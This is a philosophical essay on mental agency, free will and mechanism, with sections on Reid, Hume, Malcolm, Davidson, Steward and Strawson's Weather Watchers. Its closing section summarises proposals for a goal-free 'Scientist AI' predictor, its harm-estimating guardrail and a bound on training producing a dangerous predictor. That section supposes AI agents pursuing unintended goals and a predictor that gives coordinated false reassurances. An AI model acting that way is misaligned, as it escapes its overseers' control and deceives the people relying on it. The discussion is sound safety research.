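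This experience must involve more than a lack of control. The juror had no control over the thought about dinner, and people have no control over a song that keeps playing in their heads, but they don't usually attribute these to anyone else. Some explanations draw on theories of movement. When someone moves her arm, her brain may predict how the movement will feel and compare that with what happens, and a match makes the movement feel like hers. Boyle describes Joëlle Proust's proposal that we have similar comparison mechanisms for thinking, whose failure might explain thought insertion. Seli notes a difficulty that John Campbell raised. To confirm that a thought is the one the person meant to think, such a mechanism would have to be sensitive to what the thought means. How it could predict the thought about the lamp before the juror has had it is unclear. Boyle posed much the same puzzle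 about intending.

Wu suggests instead that symptoms of this kind might come from thoughts that are persistently automatic and not controlled by the patient's intentions. That avoids the need for a prediction but makes it harder to explain why a song stuck in someone's head doesn't feel inserted.

A feeling of doing or not doing something is weak evidence about whether one did it. Seli describes a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which two people jointly moved a cursor around a screen showing about fifty objects. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters, and on some trials she forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The real participant heard the object's name through headphones thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants rated the stop as more intended when they heard the name shortly before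 it, although they hadn't caused the stop.

Strawson relies partly on how thinking feels. He says that after the preparation he finds himself waiting for something to come. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may influence this experience. In a 2014 study that Seli cites, Margaret Lynn and colleagues had people read essays against free will, then measured how much shorter the interval between a voluntary action and its effect seemed than it was. Psychologists use this shortening as an indirect sign of a sense of agency, and it was smaller after the essays. The study tested bodily actions, so it shows at most that a theory could change how thinking feels. The same doubt applies to philosophers who believe that they are active and find that thinking feels like an activity.

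### If most thinking is passive

The Activity Argument could survive even if Strawson is right that most human thinking happens to us. Descartes already classed most perceptions as passions, and a defender of the argument needs only one kind of thinking that begins a change. If passive things can't begin changes, then a mind that begins even one doesn't consist entirely of passive things.

The argument would apply to much less, though. It would give us no reason to deny that matter could have the thought about the lamp, or even judge that the witness was wrong, since on Strawson's view neither is something the juror does. Rousseau thought that judging was exactly what a passive thing could not do. The argument would still apply to the juror's setting her mind to the question and keeping it there, which is close to what Cudworth meant when he said that matter could not concentrate.

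Yet these acts aren't obviously starting points either. She set her mind to the question because the judge had told her to and because she cares about getting it right. She brought her mind back from dinner because she noticed that it had wandered, and she didn't decide to notice. Seli says more generally that our volitions come from our beliefs and desires, even when they seem to come from nowhere. Wu grants that intentions may always arise automatically, and says this bears on whether an action is free or rational but not on whether it is an action.

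Wu and Hieronymi give good reasons to think that much of our thinking is active, in the sense that intentions guide it or reasons govern it. Neither sense requires the juror to be the ultimate source of any change. A defender of the Activity Argument has to claim that the juror's beliefs and desires influence her without settling what she does, and that she herself determines the rest. The feeling of concentrating can't confirm this, just as Rousseau's priest couldn't learn from the feeling of moving his arm what caused him to will the movement.

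## Whether an agent can be a mechanism

If the juror herself determines what her beliefs and desires leave open, she is a cause in her own right. Philosophers call this agent causation, meaning that a person causes something to happen, which is more than an event or state in her causing it. An agent with this power could not be a mechanism, because a mechanism's behaviour is fully explained by its parts and the causes acting on them. Thomas Reid gave the classic defence of agent causation. In the twentieth century, Norman Malcolm reached a similar conclusion without appealing to a special power. He asked how a person's reasons could explain her movements if her nervous system already explained every one of them.

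### Reid's active power

Reid's *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) relies on the principle that every change has a cause with the power to produce it. When something changes, either it produces the change in itself or some other being does. Reid says that whatever produces the change has active power, and he uses the words "cause" and "agent" only for beings that have it.

Reid defines the liberty of a moral agent as "a power over the determinations of his own will". A person is free in an action if she had the power to will it and the power not to. If something involuntary in her mind or her circumstances made her will it, she wasn't free, and Reid says she did not act at all. He thinks that "necessary agent" is a contradiction in terms, because a person who acts from necessity is only an instrument.

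Why must a being with active power have a will and an understanding? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* sets out his reasoning, which comes to this:

1. A person has power over some of her actions, such as raising her arm.
2. If she has power over an end, she has power over whatever else she must do to reach it.
3. To raise her arm, she must will to raise it, and willing is something she does.
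4. So she has power over her willing, and therefore has a will.
5. Power over willing is the power to will or to refrain, which requires the ability to weigh reasons, and so an understanding.

The second step covers only what the person does, since it would be absurd if it covered everything that has to happen. Reid points out that a man who shoots his neighbour kills him, even though he doesn't give the ball its speed or the gunpowder its force. The argument therefore depends on whether willing is something the person does. Reid's evidence is that we are conscious of making an effort when we choose. This evidence is weaker than he thought, since the people in Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment felt to some degree that they had intended a stop that someone else had forced.

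Reid himself has doubts about the last step. He says we can perhaps conceive of a being that has power over its will but no judgement to guide it. He rules this out because such a power would be useless, and he thinks nature contains no useless powers. Someone who doesn't share this assumption could accept that there are agents without understanding.

Reid thinks that physical causes are not really causes. People once believed the sun, the sea and the winds were alive, he says, and we still use active verbs for them out of habit. Science discovers the laws that events follow, but "laws of nature are not agents", only rules by which some unknown cause acts. A sailor who learns that high water comes a certain number of hours after the moon crosses the meridian knows all he needs to know about the tides, but he doesn't know what moves the water. Reid does not claim to know either, and he leaves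 open whether God moves matter directly or through subordinate agents.

On Reid's view, the attraction and repulsion that Priestley found in matter would be regularities, not powers that belong to it, and neither a watch nor a brain would cause anything in the strict sense. Reid was unsure what liberty animals might have, but he thought they always follow whichever appetite or habit is strongest at the time. If they do, a dog that runs to its bowl is not an agent in his sense.

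### Hume's challenge

David Hume denied that we have any idea of the power Reid describes. He held that our simple ideas are copies of earlier sensations or feelings, so in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) he looked for an experience that the idea of power could have been copied from. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but nothing that connects them. We don't observe a connection between the will and the body either. We have to learn from experience that our fingers obey the will and our liver doesn't, and a man whose arm has just become paralysed may try to move it, feeling as able as ever. In both cases we find only that one sort of event regularly follows another, and that we come to expect the second when we meet the first. If causation is no more than this, the will moves an arm in the same sense that one ball moves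 another, and Reid's distinction between agents and physical causes fails.

In *Active Power in General* (2004), a modernised text of his first essay on the subject, Reid concedes that we neither perceive power with our senses nor find it by introspection. He uses a similar example, of a man who becomes paralysed in his sleep and doesn't know that he has lost the power of speech until he tries to talk. Buras (2018), in *Thomas Reid's Common Sense Philosophy of Mind*, quotes Reid's admission that we perceive no necessary connection between an effort of will and the bodily motion that follows.

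Reid denies that an idea has to be a copy of anything. Suppose a reader asks a librarian for the tenth book on the tenth shelf of a certain stack. The librarian can pick it out from thousands without knowing its author, subject or language, because he knows how it is related to the other books. Reid thinks we conceive of a power in the same way, through its relation to what it can produce. We can also reason about powers, which we could not do if the word "power" had no meaning. For example, we know that a silent man may have the power to speak, and that the power to carry fifty pounds differs only in degree from the power to carry a hundred.

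Reid adds that Hume's account counts too many regularities as causation, since day always follows night but night does not cause day. A follower of Hume can reply that this regularity depends on the earth's rotation, and that a cause must be followed by its effect without depending on such a further condition. This reply repairs the definition without appealing to anything like power in Reid's sense.

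Reid has the stronger argument about whether we have the idea. It doesn't follow that anyone has the power, and he accepts that a belief in one's own power can be false. He argues for the belief on the grounds that people rely on it whenever they deliberate, make promises or give advice. According to Buras, Reid put the burden of proof on any philosopher who rejects a common-sense belief like this one, who must give independent arguments against it and explain why everyone makes the mistake. The demand is reasonable, but it may not apply here. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise has to believe that what she does depends on what she decides, but it is much less obvious that she has to believe that nothing earlier settled her decision.

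### The regress of willing

Another objection, which Reid traces to Hobbes, is that power over the will leads to an infinite series. The objection defines freedom as the ability to do what one wills. If this definition applies to willing itself, a person is free to will something only if she can will it when she wills to will it. The second willing would need a third, and so on. Hobbes concluded that freedom belongs to actions and not to the will.

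Reid replies that this uses the wrong definition of freedom. When people say that something is in a man's power only if it depends on his will, they are thinking of outward effects and assume that the will itself is an exception. In the same way, someone who says that everything depends on God does not mean to include God. Reid holds that an act of will is an effect and must have a cause, either the person or some other being. He finds the first as easy to conceive as the second. The person causes her act of will directly, without an earlier act of will.

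That stops Hobbes's regress, but Reid's own principles may lead to another. He says a cause produces its effect by exerting its power. When the juror exerts her power to make a decision, her exertion seems to be a change in her, and Reid thinks every change has a cause. If she causes this change by a further exertion, that exertion also needs a cause, and so on without end.

Reid could reply that the exertion is her causing the decision, not a separate change that she undergoes. This is consistent, but it means that nothing fully explains why she exerted her power when she did and not a minute later. Her reasons can't, because Reid thinks that they influence her without determining what she wills.

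### Gregory's porter

Reid's opponents, whom he called defenders of necessity, thought that motives determine what people do. Priestley compared motives to weights in a balance. Reid observed that this would require a law like Newton's law of motion, under which every action would be proportional to the force of the motives and in their direction. James Gregory, a relative of Reid's and a professor of medicine at Edinburgh, took the comparison literally. *James Gregory (1753-1821) and Scottish Scientific Metaphysics, 1750-1800* (Barfoot, 1983) describes how Gregory tried to refute necessity in 1792 with a diagram from Newton.

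The diagram shows what happens when two forces act on a body at the same time. Two lines from point A, AB and AC, represent the forces. Each line points in the direction of its force and has a length proportional to the force's strength. A line from B parallel to AC and a line from C parallel to AB meet at D, completing a parallelogram. The body moves along the diagonal AD and reaches D in the time it would have taken to reach B or C under one force alone.

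Gregory then puts a porter at A. He gives the exact terms in *Letters from Dr. James Gregory of Edinburgh* (1819), his correspondence with the clergyman Alexander Crombie. The porter can earn a guinea a mile for carrying a letter along AB or half a guinea a mile for carrying it along AC, but not both. Since the first offer is twice the second, AB is twice as long as AC. Suppose AB runs due east and AC due north. If the offers combined like forces, the porter would go one mile north for every two miles east, at an angle of about 27 degrees to AB, and would earn nothing because he was on neither road.

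No porter would do this. He takes the road to B, and the offer of half a guinea a mile has no effect on where he walks. Gregory concluded that a motive can occur without its action, whereas a force always contributes to the motion of the body it acts on. He thought this so clear that the experiment was unnecessary, and he accused his opponents of arguing in bad faith. Reid agreed with him but doubted the proof. He thought the difference between motives and physical causes was self-evident, and told Gregory that "Nothing is more difficult than to demonstrate what is self-evident."

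Crombie answered for the necessitarians in 1793. His main reply was that two causes, such as gravity and anger, can both necessitate their effects without producing the same kind of effect. He also argued that the two offers are directly opposed, because accepting one means losing the other, so the porter has no motive to take the diagonal.

Crombie added that the weaker offer does have an effect, because it makes the porter less eager. A porter who can earn ten guineas by going east and nine by going west will go east, but less readily than if the western offer were only one guinea. Gregory objected that he was talking about overt actions, which anyone can observe, and that Crombie had retreated to invisible effects. Psychologists have since strengthened Crombie's case by finding that people generally take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, a delay that anyone can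 observe.

His main reply is enough to defeat Gregory's argument, though. On a balance, a pan holding ten pounds sinks all the way against one holding nine. An electronic comparator gives one of two outputs and never a compromise between them. The parts obey the ordinary laws of physics, but they are arranged so that the stronger of two opposing influences alone determines the result. If the porter's brain compares the offers in a similar way, he will take the road to B for wholly mechanical reasons.

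Gregory practically admitted this in the letters. He said that the diagonal follows only if each motive is constantly conjoined with its own action, and that a necessitarian needn't believe this. He pointed out that evidence can compel belief even if that kind of evidence doesn't always produce it. Likewise, the two offers together might compel the porter to go to B, even though the smaller offer alone would have sent him to C.

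Gregory was right that motives are not pushes. He described a motive as "that for the sake of which" someone acts, and a stone does not roll downhill for the sake of anything. A mechanist has to explain how the porter can be walking for the sake of the guineas if his nerves and muscles account for every step.

### Malcolm on neural explanation

Norman Malcolm argued in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) that no mechanist could explain this. His example is a man who climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from a roof. We ordinarily explain his climbing by saying that he wants the hat and believes that he has to climb to get it. Malcolm asks us to suppose that scientists have a complete theory of the nervous system, and argues roughly as follows:

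1. The theory explains every movement of the man's body, apart from those due to outside forces, by earlier states of his nervous system.
2. His desires and intentions are not among the states that the theory uses.
3. So, given the state of his nervous system, his legs would have moved as they did whether or not he wanted the hat.
4. So he did not climb *because* he wanted the hat.
5. If what people want and intend never makes a difference to how they move, they never act.

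Malcolm pointed out that asserting something is an action, so if the theory excludes action, nobody can assert that it is true of himself without doing something it excludes. He concluded that a person could not coherently accept that the theory was true of himself, but he did not think this proved it false.

The third step does not follow from the first two. We can explain why the liquid in a thermometer rises by describing the motion of molecules, without using the word "heat". The liquid still would not have risen without heat, because the heat consists in that motion. If wanting the hat similarly consists in some state of the man's nervous system, then without the want his nervous system would have been in a different state, and he might have stayed on the ground.

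Malcolm argued against combining the two explanations this way. He thought that wanting and doing are connected by meaning. If a man wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it, is able to climb and has no reason not to, then he climbs, and if he doesn't, we doubt that he really wanted it. The connection between a neural state and a muscle is just a fact about how our bodies happen to work. Malcolm concluded that the first connection could not depend on the second. But a working corkscrew can, by definition, draw corks, and explaining how a particular one does it still takes facts about steel and cork.

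Daniel Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, asked why mechanical explanations seem to drive out reasons. He thought that we generalise from cases where they really do. One of his examples is a digger wasp, which brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the nest, and then comes out and drags the cricket inside. This looks like sensible caution. But if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, she returns it to the entrance and inspects the nest again, and she may do this dozens of times. (Later writers have questioned whether the wasps are really so rigid.)

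When we learn this, we stop crediting the wasp with a reason for her inspections. Dennett argues that we change our minds because she fails to take account of what she has already found out. A mechanism that did take account of such things would not give us the same reason for doubt. He gives the example of a chess computer, whose circuits determine every move. An opponent who wants to predict its next move still does best to work out which move would be a good one. Explaining the move by the circuits does not rule out explaining it by the fact that it is a good move.

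Malcolm could grant that it is useful to treat the computer as if it had reasons, but deny that it has any. The man on the ladder actually wants his hat, and that is why he is climbing. So a mechanist still has to explain what it takes for someone to act for a reason.

### Davidson on reasons as causes

Donald Davidson had proposed an answer a decade earlier, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons make sense of actions without causing them. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. Suppose a man has promised to water his neighbour's plants and is also curious to see the inside of her house. Either reason would make sense of his going in. If he went only because he was curious, something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson's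 explanation is that the man's curiosity caused him to go in and his promise didn't.

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson added that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself a physical event, even though no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. On this view, the neural explanation of the man's climb and the explanation that cites his reason describe the same cause in different words.

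Jaegwon Kim (1989), in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion*, defended the principle that an event can't have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. This principle explains why Malcolm's argument is tempting. Davidson's theory is consistent with the principle, because if the desire is a neural event, the two explanations are not independent.

But Kim and others objected that this might not be enough to give the desire any influence *as a desire*. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's singing shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but it is irrelevant to the breaking, which is caused by the pitch and loudness of the sound. Perhaps what the man wants is similarly irrelevant to the movement of his legs.

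The cases differ. If the soprano had sung other words at the same pitch and volume, the glass would still have broken, but if the man had wanted his gloves from the cellar instead of his hat from the roof, he would have gone downstairs. What he does varies systematically with what he wants, and a mechanist can explain this by the way his brain stores and uses information about hats and cellars. Some philosophers will say that this dependence is still not causation by the desire as such, but they then need to explain why a reason must do more than make this sort of difference.

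### The nervous climber

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson described a problem with his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not drop the man intentionally. So for an action to be intentional, the reason has to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

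One suggestion is that an intention has to guide the movement as well as start it. A climber who meant to let go would open his fingers further if the rope caught on his glove, while the nervous climber's hands would shake the same way whatever the rope did. A mechanist can readily explain this kind of guidance, since machines often correct their movements by comparing where they are with where they should be.

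Peacocke accepts that guidance is necessary for intentional action but doubts that any purely causal theory can explain the standard of success that an intention sets. Someone tracing a picture who lets her pen slip off the line has failed by her own standard. Peacocke does not claim to have shown that no causal theory could explain this. A mechanist might try to explain it by her readiness to notice the slip, correct it and do better next time. The dispute would then be the same as the one over Kant's spontaneity, about whether this readiness amounts to a standard she sets herself or only to a disposition to behave as if she had one.

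### The disappearing agent

Even if a causal theorist could repair the account of the climber, it may still leave out the agent. In the usual causal story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. David Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, objects that nobody does anything in this story, because the person is only the place where these events occur.

This objection may seem too demanding. When muscles and acids break down a meal in someone's stomach, she digests it, and nobody thinks this description leaves her out. Velleman would reply that acting requires a kind of participation that digesting doesn't. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's casual remarks provoke increasingly sharp replies from him, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had led him, over several weeks, to resolve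 to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking and not he.

Reid would say that the agent herself is missing, as a cause in her own right. Velleman wanted to explain her participation without this extra cause, so he looked for something in a person's psychology that does an agent's job of considering the motives that might move her and adding support to those that give her the best reason to act. He thought that a desire to act in accordance with reasons could do this. A person can step back from her anger or her hunger and ask whether to act on it. She can't step back from her concern for reasons, because she would still be using it to ask whether she should act on it. Velleman says that she takes part when this desire, which was not at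 work in the quarrel, adds its force to one of her other motives.

One objection is that this desire is just another state in her. If resentment can move her without her participation, perhaps a concern for reasons can too, as it might in someone who compulsively lists pros and cons before every meal. Velleman also has difficulty explaining a smoker who lights a cigarette against her own better judgement. She seems to be acting, even though the motive that is supposed to represent her has been outweighed. He can reply that she acts less fully than someone who follows her judgement, which is plausible if agency comes in degrees.

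Velleman's proposal is still a serious answer to Reid. Reid assumed that if events in a person cause her decision, then something other than the person has caused it. Velleman shows that this doesn't follow if one of those events plays the role we mean when we say she decided. Anyone who thinks the agent is still missing has to explain what she would contribute that such a motive could not.

### Steward on settling what happens

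Helen Steward thinks that the agent would *settle* something. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that action is incompatible with determinism, the view that the state of the world at any time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Many philosophers have argued that determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility. Steward's claim is stronger, because it would also rule out a cat's jumping onto a wall. Her argument has three premises:

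1. If determinism is true, the future is not open.
2. If there are animals that move themselves, the future is open.
3. There are animals that move themselves.

It follows that determinism is false. The second premise is the controversial one. Steward thinks that when an animal acts, it settles at that moment how some part of its body will move. If earlier events had settled this, the animal would have nothing left to settle. Like Reid, she thinks an agent has the power to refrain from what it does. She doesn't share his requirement that an agent have a sophisticated understanding, so she can count many animals as agents.

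A compatibilist, who thinks that agency and determinism can both exist, will reply that "settle" has two meanings. In one sense, something is settled as soon as earlier facts and the laws of nature guarantee it. In the other sense, the cat settles whether it will jump if this depends on what the cat sees, wants and does. Both can be true of the same jump. Events a thousand years ago may have guaranteed that the cat would jump, but only by leading to a cat that wanted to get onto the wall, so the cat's own contribution was still necessary.

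Steward will say that this isn't enough, because the cat is then only a stage in a process that it can do nothing to alter. But the compatibilist can ask what we would say if physicists discovered that the laws of nature are deterministic. John Martin Fischer has argued that our view of ourselves as responsible agents should not depend on such a discovery, and the point seems even stronger for cats. It would be more reasonable to conclude that jumping had never required an open future than that no cat had ever jumped onto a wall. Steward can reply that our confidence that cats jump is evidence against determinism, but it would be surprising if observing animals could show us that the laws of nature are not deterministic.

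Even if Steward is right about determinism, she hasn't yet shown that an agent can't be a mechanism. A device that rings a bell when a radium atom decays is a mechanism, and its behaviour isn't determined in advance. Steward agrees that chance alone doesn't make anything an agent, so she adds that an animal as a whole can affect what its parts do, and that this influence is not just the sum of the parts' effects on one another.

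A mechanist already believes, in one sense, that a whole can influence its parts. A thermostat and a boiler together keep each other's behaviour within limits, and the arrangement of a brain affects what each neuron in it does. Steward needs the animal to have an influence that its parts, their arrangement and the causes acting on them do not fully explain. If it has one, some neurons should sometimes behave in ways that their chemistry, their connections, the signals they receive and chance cannot together explain, but physiologists have not found any that do.

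## Whether there could be a thinker that never acts

The claim that a thinker must be an agent can mean that thinking is itself something the thinker does, as Wu holds of the juror's concentration, or that whatever thinks must be able to act on the world. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A woman who lies still and adds 67 and 78 is doing something, although she changes nothing outside herself. Even if Galen Strawson is right that most thoughts simply come to us, they might still come only to creatures that can move.

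The second claim can't be about what a thinker is able to do at each moment. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues at the University of Utah paralyse him completely with a form of curare while they kept him breathing. He later reported that he had been fully conscious throughout. But Smith had moved around all his life before the experiment. The harder question is whether something could think if it had never been able to do anything.

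### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagines a species that would think without ever acting. The Weather Watchers live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they think of the world as existing independently of them. A Watcher may see dark clouds, expect rain and hope that it comes soon. But Watchers are constitutionally unable to behave in any way. They aren't even disposed to move, so their condition differs from paralysis, which stops a body from doing what it would otherwise do.

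Strawson is a materialist, so he takes a Watcher's mind to be as physical as its roots. He uses the Watchers to argue that behaviour isn't central to the nature of mind. In an earlier chapter, he argues for the same conclusion using a machine that has a round hole and a square hole. The machine sorts circles from squares because each shape fits through only one of the holes, yet nobody thinks it has a mind. So behaving as if one can tell shapes apart isn't enough for having a mind, and if Watchers are possible, it isn't necessary either.

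Strawson defines a mental being in terms of experience, as one that there is something it is like to be. He includes beings in dreamless sleep if they have all the equipment for experience. A Watcher clearly meets this definition. But Strawson says that in drawing the line here he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument", and a philosopher who thinks that behaviour matters will draw it somewhere else. The example of the Watchers therefore has to be convincing without the definition.

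### Belief and desire without behaviour

Many functionalists will deny that Watchers have beliefs or desires. Robert Stalnaker's definitions in *Inquiry* (1984) show why. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. A Watcher has no dispositions to act, so by these definitions it neither wants rain nor expects it.

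People also want things they can do nothing about. A bride may want sunshine tomorrow. Stalnaker can say that she would do something if she thought it would work, such as paying a pilot to disperse the clouds. This is harder to say of someone who wishes her team had won a final in 1966. Her wish doesn't seem to consist in what she would do with a time machine. Strawson connects desire primarily with being pleased if something happens and disappointed if it doesn't, and a Watcher could be pleased or disappointed.

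A functionalist can rely less on action, because a mental state's usual pattern of causes and effects includes its effects on other mental states. Dark clouds cause a Watcher to expect rain, and the expectation pleases it because it wants rain, which is much of the usual pattern. The functionalist still has to explain what makes this state pleasure rather than dread. Many functionalists would answer that creatures try to prolong what pleases them, but this explanation depends on behaviour again. Strawson would answer that pleasure feels different from dread. The example of the Watchers doesn't settle this disagreement, because anyone who finds them possible has already accepted that what a feeling is doesn't depend on what it makes a creature do.

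David Lewis proposed a way for functionalists to allow for unusual individuals. On his view, a man can be in pain without ever wincing, if he is in the state that has the usual causes and effects of pain in his population. This would cover a human born paralysed, but not the Watchers, because no member of their species has ever moved.

Functionalists may have a better answer. Suppose a surgeon could connect a Watcher's brain to a pair of legs with fairly simple wiring, and the Watcher then walked to shelter whenever it saw hail coming. The surgeon could also make a stone walk to shelter, but only by attaching a robot that detected the hail and chose where to go. The Watcher's brain would have been doing both before the surgery. A functionalist could reasonably count this as belief and keep most of her theory, but she would have to concede that a believer need not be able to act.

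We can easily picture ourselves stuck in the ground and staring at the sky, and then attribute our own beliefs and desires to the Watchers, so the ease of imagining them is weak evidence that they are possible. Biology also gives us a reason to think that Watchers are unlikely to evolve, because brains use a lot of energy. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock, fixes itself there for life and breaks down most of its simple brain. But this doesn't show that Watchers are impossible.

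### Whether seeing requires moving

Another objection is that a Watcher couldn't even see the clouds. Alva Noë argues in *Action in Perception* (2004) that perceiving is something we do, and that it depends on practical knowledge of how things would look if we moved. A plate seen at an angle projects an oval onto the eye. Noë thinks we see the plate as round because we implicitly understand how that oval would change if we leaned over the plate. A creature that had never moved would have had no chance to learn this.

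Moving ourselves helps us interpret what we see. If you press gently on the side of one eye, the room seems to jump, but when you turn your eyes normally, it stays still. The usual explanation is that the brain takes account of the eye movements it commands. A Watcher commands no movements, so if the wind made it sway, it couldn't tell in this way whether it or the landscape had moved. But it might be able to tell from what it sees, because everything in view shifts together when it sways, whereas a passing cloud moves against the hills.

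If an optical device keeps an image fixed on one part of a person's retina, the image fades within seconds, but it returns if the light flickers. This suggests that the eye needs change but not necessarily movement, and the weather can supply change without the Watcher acting.

### The kitten experiment

The best-known evidence about movement and vision comes from an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, published in 1963. They kept eight pairs of kittens in darkness from birth until the kittens were eight to twelve weeks old, and allowed two other pairs some time in the light but prevented them from walking during it. Then, for three hours a day, they put each pair in a carousel inside a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and chains passed its movements on to a small gondola that carried the other kitten. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes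 move in much the same way, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement.

After about thirty hours in the carousel on average, the active kittens in the eight dark-reared pairs began to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, but the passive kittens did not. Held and Hein also tested all the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just under one side and a drop under the other. Each active kitten stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of its trials, while the passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of running freely in a lighted room, the passive kittens performed normally.

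Seeing things move was therefore not enough for these kittens to learn to guide their bodies by sight. They seem to have needed to see what changed when they themselves moved. But the two kittens were only approximately matched. The passive kitten could turn its head and move its legs in the gondola, and it may have paid less attention to stripes it couldn't control. Richard Walk and colleagues studied the role of attention in the 1980s and reported that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without moving themselves around if they had something interesting to watch.

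We can learn very little from the experiment about whether the passive kittens had minds. Their eyes followed a moving hand, so they could see it in some sense, and they moved about freely in the dark for most of the day. They lacked a connection between sight and their limbs. A Watcher has no limbs to guide, so it would have no use for this connection.

In a later progress report, Hein says that kittens can't learn to reach for things by sight until they have learned to walk by sight. He suggests that eye movements might be the innate link that makes all such learning possible. If he is right, even the passive kittens had the beginnings of the skill. But his theory is about visually guided movement, and it doesn't imply that an animal with fixed eyes would see nothing.

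Some people have perceived and thought with very limited movement. In 1997, Iain Gilchrist and colleagues described a student who had been unable to move her eyes since birth and yet could read. She made small, quick head movements instead, which suggests that the movement mattered more than the muscles that produced it. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan was born with cerebral palsy so severe that he couldn't speak or control his limbs. When he was eleven, a drug gave him enough control of his neck to type with a stick strapped to his forehead, and he wrote down poems he had been composing in his head.

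Nolan's case shows that a rich mental life can develop with hardly any ability to act on the world. But he wasn't a Weather Watcher. He could answer questions with his eyes, and his family talked to him and looked after him. It would be extremely difficult to learn anything from a human Weather Watcher, because someone who had never moved could not tell us what she had been thinking.

### What a Watcher could do in its head

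Strawson's description allows a Watcher to think on purpose. It might try to remember how last year's storm began or count the days since it last rained. Wu and Peacocke would call these mental actions, so on their accounts a Watcher would be an agent that can't act on the world. Strawson would credit it with less mental action, but Seli finds two kinds in Strawson's account, willing and preparing the mind for thoughts, and neither requires movement.

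Suppose a Watcher can't direct its attention or set itself a question. It expects rain when it sees clouds, and stops expecting it when the sky clears. This Watcher never does anything, even in its head, but its expectations still respond to what it sees. If it gives them up because it understands that rain comes from clouds, they are active in the sense that reasons govern them. If blue light merely switches off a state in its brain, they aren't active in this sense, and the Watcher is more like the electronic comparator.

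A Watcher that does understand would be a very limited thinker. The juror remembered the broken street lamp because she was looking for an objection to the witness's story. This Watcher couldn't look for objections, so it would correct a mistake only if the evidence happened to come into view. Still, people spend a lot of time letting their thoughts drift, and nobody says they have stopped thinking. A thinker seems to need mental action to investigate something, but not to have thoughts and beliefs about it.

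### A predictor without goals

The Watchers want things but can't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientists Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), proposes something close to the reverse, a machine called Scientist AI that answers questions but wants nothing. They propose it because they fear that powerful AI agents will pursue goals that nobody intended.

They think dangerous agency requires three things:

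- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.
- **Affordances** are the ways in which a system can affect the world.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal.

A Watcher has intelligence and goals but no affordances, whereas Scientist AI would have intelligence, very narrow affordances and no goals. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what it means to lack goals with a program that sorts items into classes. The program has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its training artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

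The 2025 design has two main parts. A world model produces theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

A theory that takes three more bits to state than another starts with an eighth of its weight. The inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories by weight. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally short and fit the trial results equally well, but one predicts a 40 per cent chance of liver damage and the other predicts none. If these are the only theories, the machine should give a 20 per cent chance. A system that relied on only one of them would be overconfident, and might call the drug safe.

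The machine also has to distinguish what is true from what people say. If it only learned to imitate human writing, it might also imitate human goals and lies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore label most of its training text as claims that someone made. Given "the minister said the bridge is safe", the system has to work out whether the bridge is safe, since that is one possible explanation of why the minister said so.

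In this version, a Predictor estimates the probabilities, and an Explainer suggests unstated facts that might help, much as a proof sketch can help someone judge whether a theorem is true. Separate code, called the scaffold, determines which questions to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of some harm. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

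The training process is supposed to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Suppose publishing a forecast of a candidate's defeat would discourage her supporters from voting. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, it could favour forecasts that help make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never select it for the consequences of its answers. They call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still predict the effect of publishing the forecast, but its training doesn't reward it for causing that effect.

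Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit this risk with a simple bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with the same level of error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and they expect C to be small because nothing in training directly favours such a pattern. Both expectations are plausible, but they rest on assumptions about training that need testing on a real system. The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

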